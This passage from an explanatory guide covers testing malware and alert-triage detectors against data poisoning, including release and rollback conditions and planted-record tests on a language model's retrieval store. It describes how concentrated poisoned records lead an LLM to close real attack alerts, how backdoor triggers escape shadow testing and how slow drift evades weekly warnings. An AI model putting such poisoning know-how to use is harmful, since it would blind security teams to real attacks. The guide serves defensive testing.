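Most importantly, the rule bounds the detector's failure rate on random cases, and an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. If poison has changed the verdict on one file in a million, that failure rate is far below any limit the team could establish. A random sample of 300 would include the file only 0.03% of the time, but the attacker knows which file it is and will send it.

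### Run the model in shadow mode

After passing these tests, the new detector runs in shadow mode for two weeks. It scores the same live files as the current detector, but it can't raise or close any alerts. Live data can reveal problems that stored files can't, such as a broken sensor or a new version of an office program that the detector scores as malicious.

Over the two weeks, the company scans 2.8 million files. The current detector flags 2,900 and the new one 3,050. The new detector flags 275 files that the current one passed, and passes 125 that the current one flagged. Analysts examine all 125 first, because those alerts would disappear after the switch. They find 122 harmless files and three malicious ones from unrelated malware families.

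Poison that affected both detectors won't make them disagree. The team could examine 300 random files that both detectors passed, but this would be weak evidence. Even if all 300 were harmless, up to 1% of the 2.8 million passed files, or 28,000, could still be malicious. Attacks are too rare for random checks of ordinary traffic to find many. The team would learn more by staging harmless imitations of attacks during the two weeks and seeing which ones the detector flags.

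A longer run would cover more unusual events, but the company would have to keep using its older detector in the meantime. Even a long run in shadow mode won't reveal a backdoor if its trigger never appears during the run.

### Decide on release and rollback in advance

Before seeing any results, the team writes down the conditions a detector must meet for deployment, so that nobody can relax them later to approve one that took months to build. Someone who didn't train the detector decides whether to deploy it.

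| Test | Condition for release | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on the second half of the harmless files | At most 130 in 100,000 | 104 |
| Leaving out each source | No family loses more files than in the repeated runs | Met after the 90 bad files were gone |
| Marked poison at 0.01% | Excess of at most 5% | 1% |
| Watch list | No changed verdicts | None |
| Shadow mode | At most five real attacks lost, no two from the same family | Three, unrelated |

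The detector may go live, though at 0.1% the marked poison still had an excess of 40%. The company accepts that risk only if its intake limits make it unlikely that 1,000 coordinated files would get through.

The team also sets conditions for a rollback, meaning a return to the previous version. It rolls back if anything changes on the watch list, which it rechecks every day, or if false alarms double. Megas and colleagues add that a team should investigate when analysts often overrule the model. Their draft recommends protected, regularly tested backups of approved models, clean training data and settings. A backup of the model alone isn't enough, because the team would have no clean data for retraining.

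The previous version of a model may have the same fault as the current one, so the team should keep several older versions and run any suspicious file through all of them. If the verdict changes between the March and April versions, for example, the poison is probably in the data added between them.

A model needs new tests after every retraining because, as Megas and colleagues note, it can be impossible to predict a change's effect without making the change and testing the result. If the company retrains weekly, it can check the threshold, the families and the watch list each time, and repeat the slower tests every few months or whenever it adds a source. The full procedure in the example takes 29 training runs: one for the first candidate, four with a source left out, five repeats, one after the repair, and 18 with planted poison. That is practical for boosted trees that train in an hour,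 but not for a network that takes a week.

Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference*, a guide to detectors of unusual activity, recommends several of the same steps. It advises teams to inject simulated anomalies, freeze updates when the data drift suspiciously, require an analyst's approval for large changes, and keep older versions. The company says the advice draws partly on its experience running such systems, but gives no test results.

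Two of its suggestions need care. One is to add the injected anomalies that the detector catches to the training data. A team that does so needs new anomalies for the next test, or the test will only measure how well the detector recognizes examples it was trained on. The other is an automatic warning when an important feature of the baseline changes by more than, for example, 20%. An attacker who raised the feature by 5% a week would never set off a warning based on weekly changes, even though the total increase after four weeks would be almost 22%. The team should also compare each version with a fixed, trusted one from months earlier.

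The damage measurements described so far come from researchers rather than security teams, and none of the researchers measured poisoning in a detector that a company relied on for live alerts. A team therefore has no published results from a similar company to compare with its own damage curve.

### Plant false cases for a language model

To test a language model that triages alerts, the team poisons a copy of the retrieval store by adding marked records in which real attacks carry the verdict "benign". The team then runs a fixed set of real attack alerts through the system and counts how many the model closes. The test system must have no connection to the real alert queue.

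In another invented example, a store holds 20,000 past cases, and the team has 300 real attack alerts, 30 of each of ten types. The team plants false records, first spread over all ten types and then all on one type.

| Planted records | Share of the store | Spread over all types: closed, of 300 | All on one type: closed, of that type's 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 12 | 2 |
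| 20 | 0.1% | 14 | 19 |
| 200 | 1% | 31 | 27 |

When 20 poisoned records are spread across all attack types, the model closes two more alerts than before, which could be chance. When all 20 are of one type, it closes nearly two-thirds of that type's alerts. A team that tested only scattered poison would greatly underestimate the risk, so it should run the concentrated test for each type of attack it must not miss.

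A language model can give different answers to the same alert, so the team should run each alert several times and count the alerts that change from "send to an analyst" to "close". The team then removes the planted records and runs the alerts again. If the number of closed alerts stays high, the system may have saved its own wrong verdicts as past cases, and removing the planted records would not repair it.

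The team should also repeat the test with one log source in the copy switched off, to see whether the model closes real alerts when its searches find nothing, as happened in the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues.

The results of these tests apply only to the version of the model that was tested. If an outside company supplies the model online, the team needs to know when it changes and must run the tests again.

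### What official texts ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these duties include declaring accuracy levels in the instructions for use and taking measures against data poisoning. The Article's text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the measures against poisoning "where appropriate". It doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand or how many cases a team must test.

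The *Article 15* guide from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, lists documented error rates and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions as evidence of compliance. A damage curve from planted poison would fit that description. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) find legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15's provisions, so a team shouldn't expect the Article to settle how much testing is enough.

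Most malware and intrusion detectors are probably not high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. A tool that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats is a harder case, because the list also covers some systems that monitor and evaluate workers.

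The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as infrastructure and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I.

The NIST draft is voluntary but closer to what a security team needs. It recommends evaluating AI defences before deployment, running adversarial tests, and blocking a release if safety or quality drops. Like Article 15, it leaves the team to set the pass marks.

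When NIST published the draft in December 2025, it planned to release a fuller version for comment in 2026. The project page still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile* because a September 2026 executive order directed US agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Participants at a January 2026 workshop discussed the need for more specific guidance and example cases, according to *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026).

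NIST is also writing more detailed security controls for different kinds of AI. For predictive AI, which includes most malware and traffic detectors, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026) offers only an annotated outline from January. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that planned incident-response guidance will cover training and testing data.

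### What a small team can do with a bought detector

A team that buys its detector usually can't retrain it, so it can't leave out sources or plant poison in the training data. It can still keep a watch list, count false alarms on its own harmless files, and run a new product alongside the old one before switching. If the product updates itself several times a day, the team can't run a two-week trial of every version. It can let a few less important machines update first, run the watch list there, and delay the update on the rest for a few hours. The delay may leave those machines without protection against an attack already under way.

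The team depends on its supplier for what it can't test itself. It can ask where the labels come from, whether the supplier has compared versions trained with and without each source, and how quickly customers can return to an earlier version. A supplier that has done the tests should be able to show the results. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to list the detection models they get from suppliers and to include those suppliers in their incident plans.

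Whether the work is worthwhile depends on its cost C, the yearly chance p of a harmful update, the chance d that the tests would catch it in time, and the loss L that this would prevent. Testing pays for itself when:

p × d × L > C

As an invented example, suppose a small team spends 40 hours a year on these checks at €80 an hour, or €3,200, and a bad update would cost it €50,000. If the checks would catch half of bad updates, they pay for themselves when the chance of a bad update is above 12.8% a year, or about one every eight years. A team should use its own numbers.

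Most of the benefit would come from catching conspicuous failures, such as an update that blocks the company's printer drivers, whether an attacker or a faulty process caused them. For a targeted attack, d is close to zero unless the affected file is on the watch list. A small team should therefore not pay for many more test files to look for one. It would probably do better to spend the money on a second source of evidence, such as network logs that the detector's supplier doesn't control, which might reveal an attack that the detector missed.
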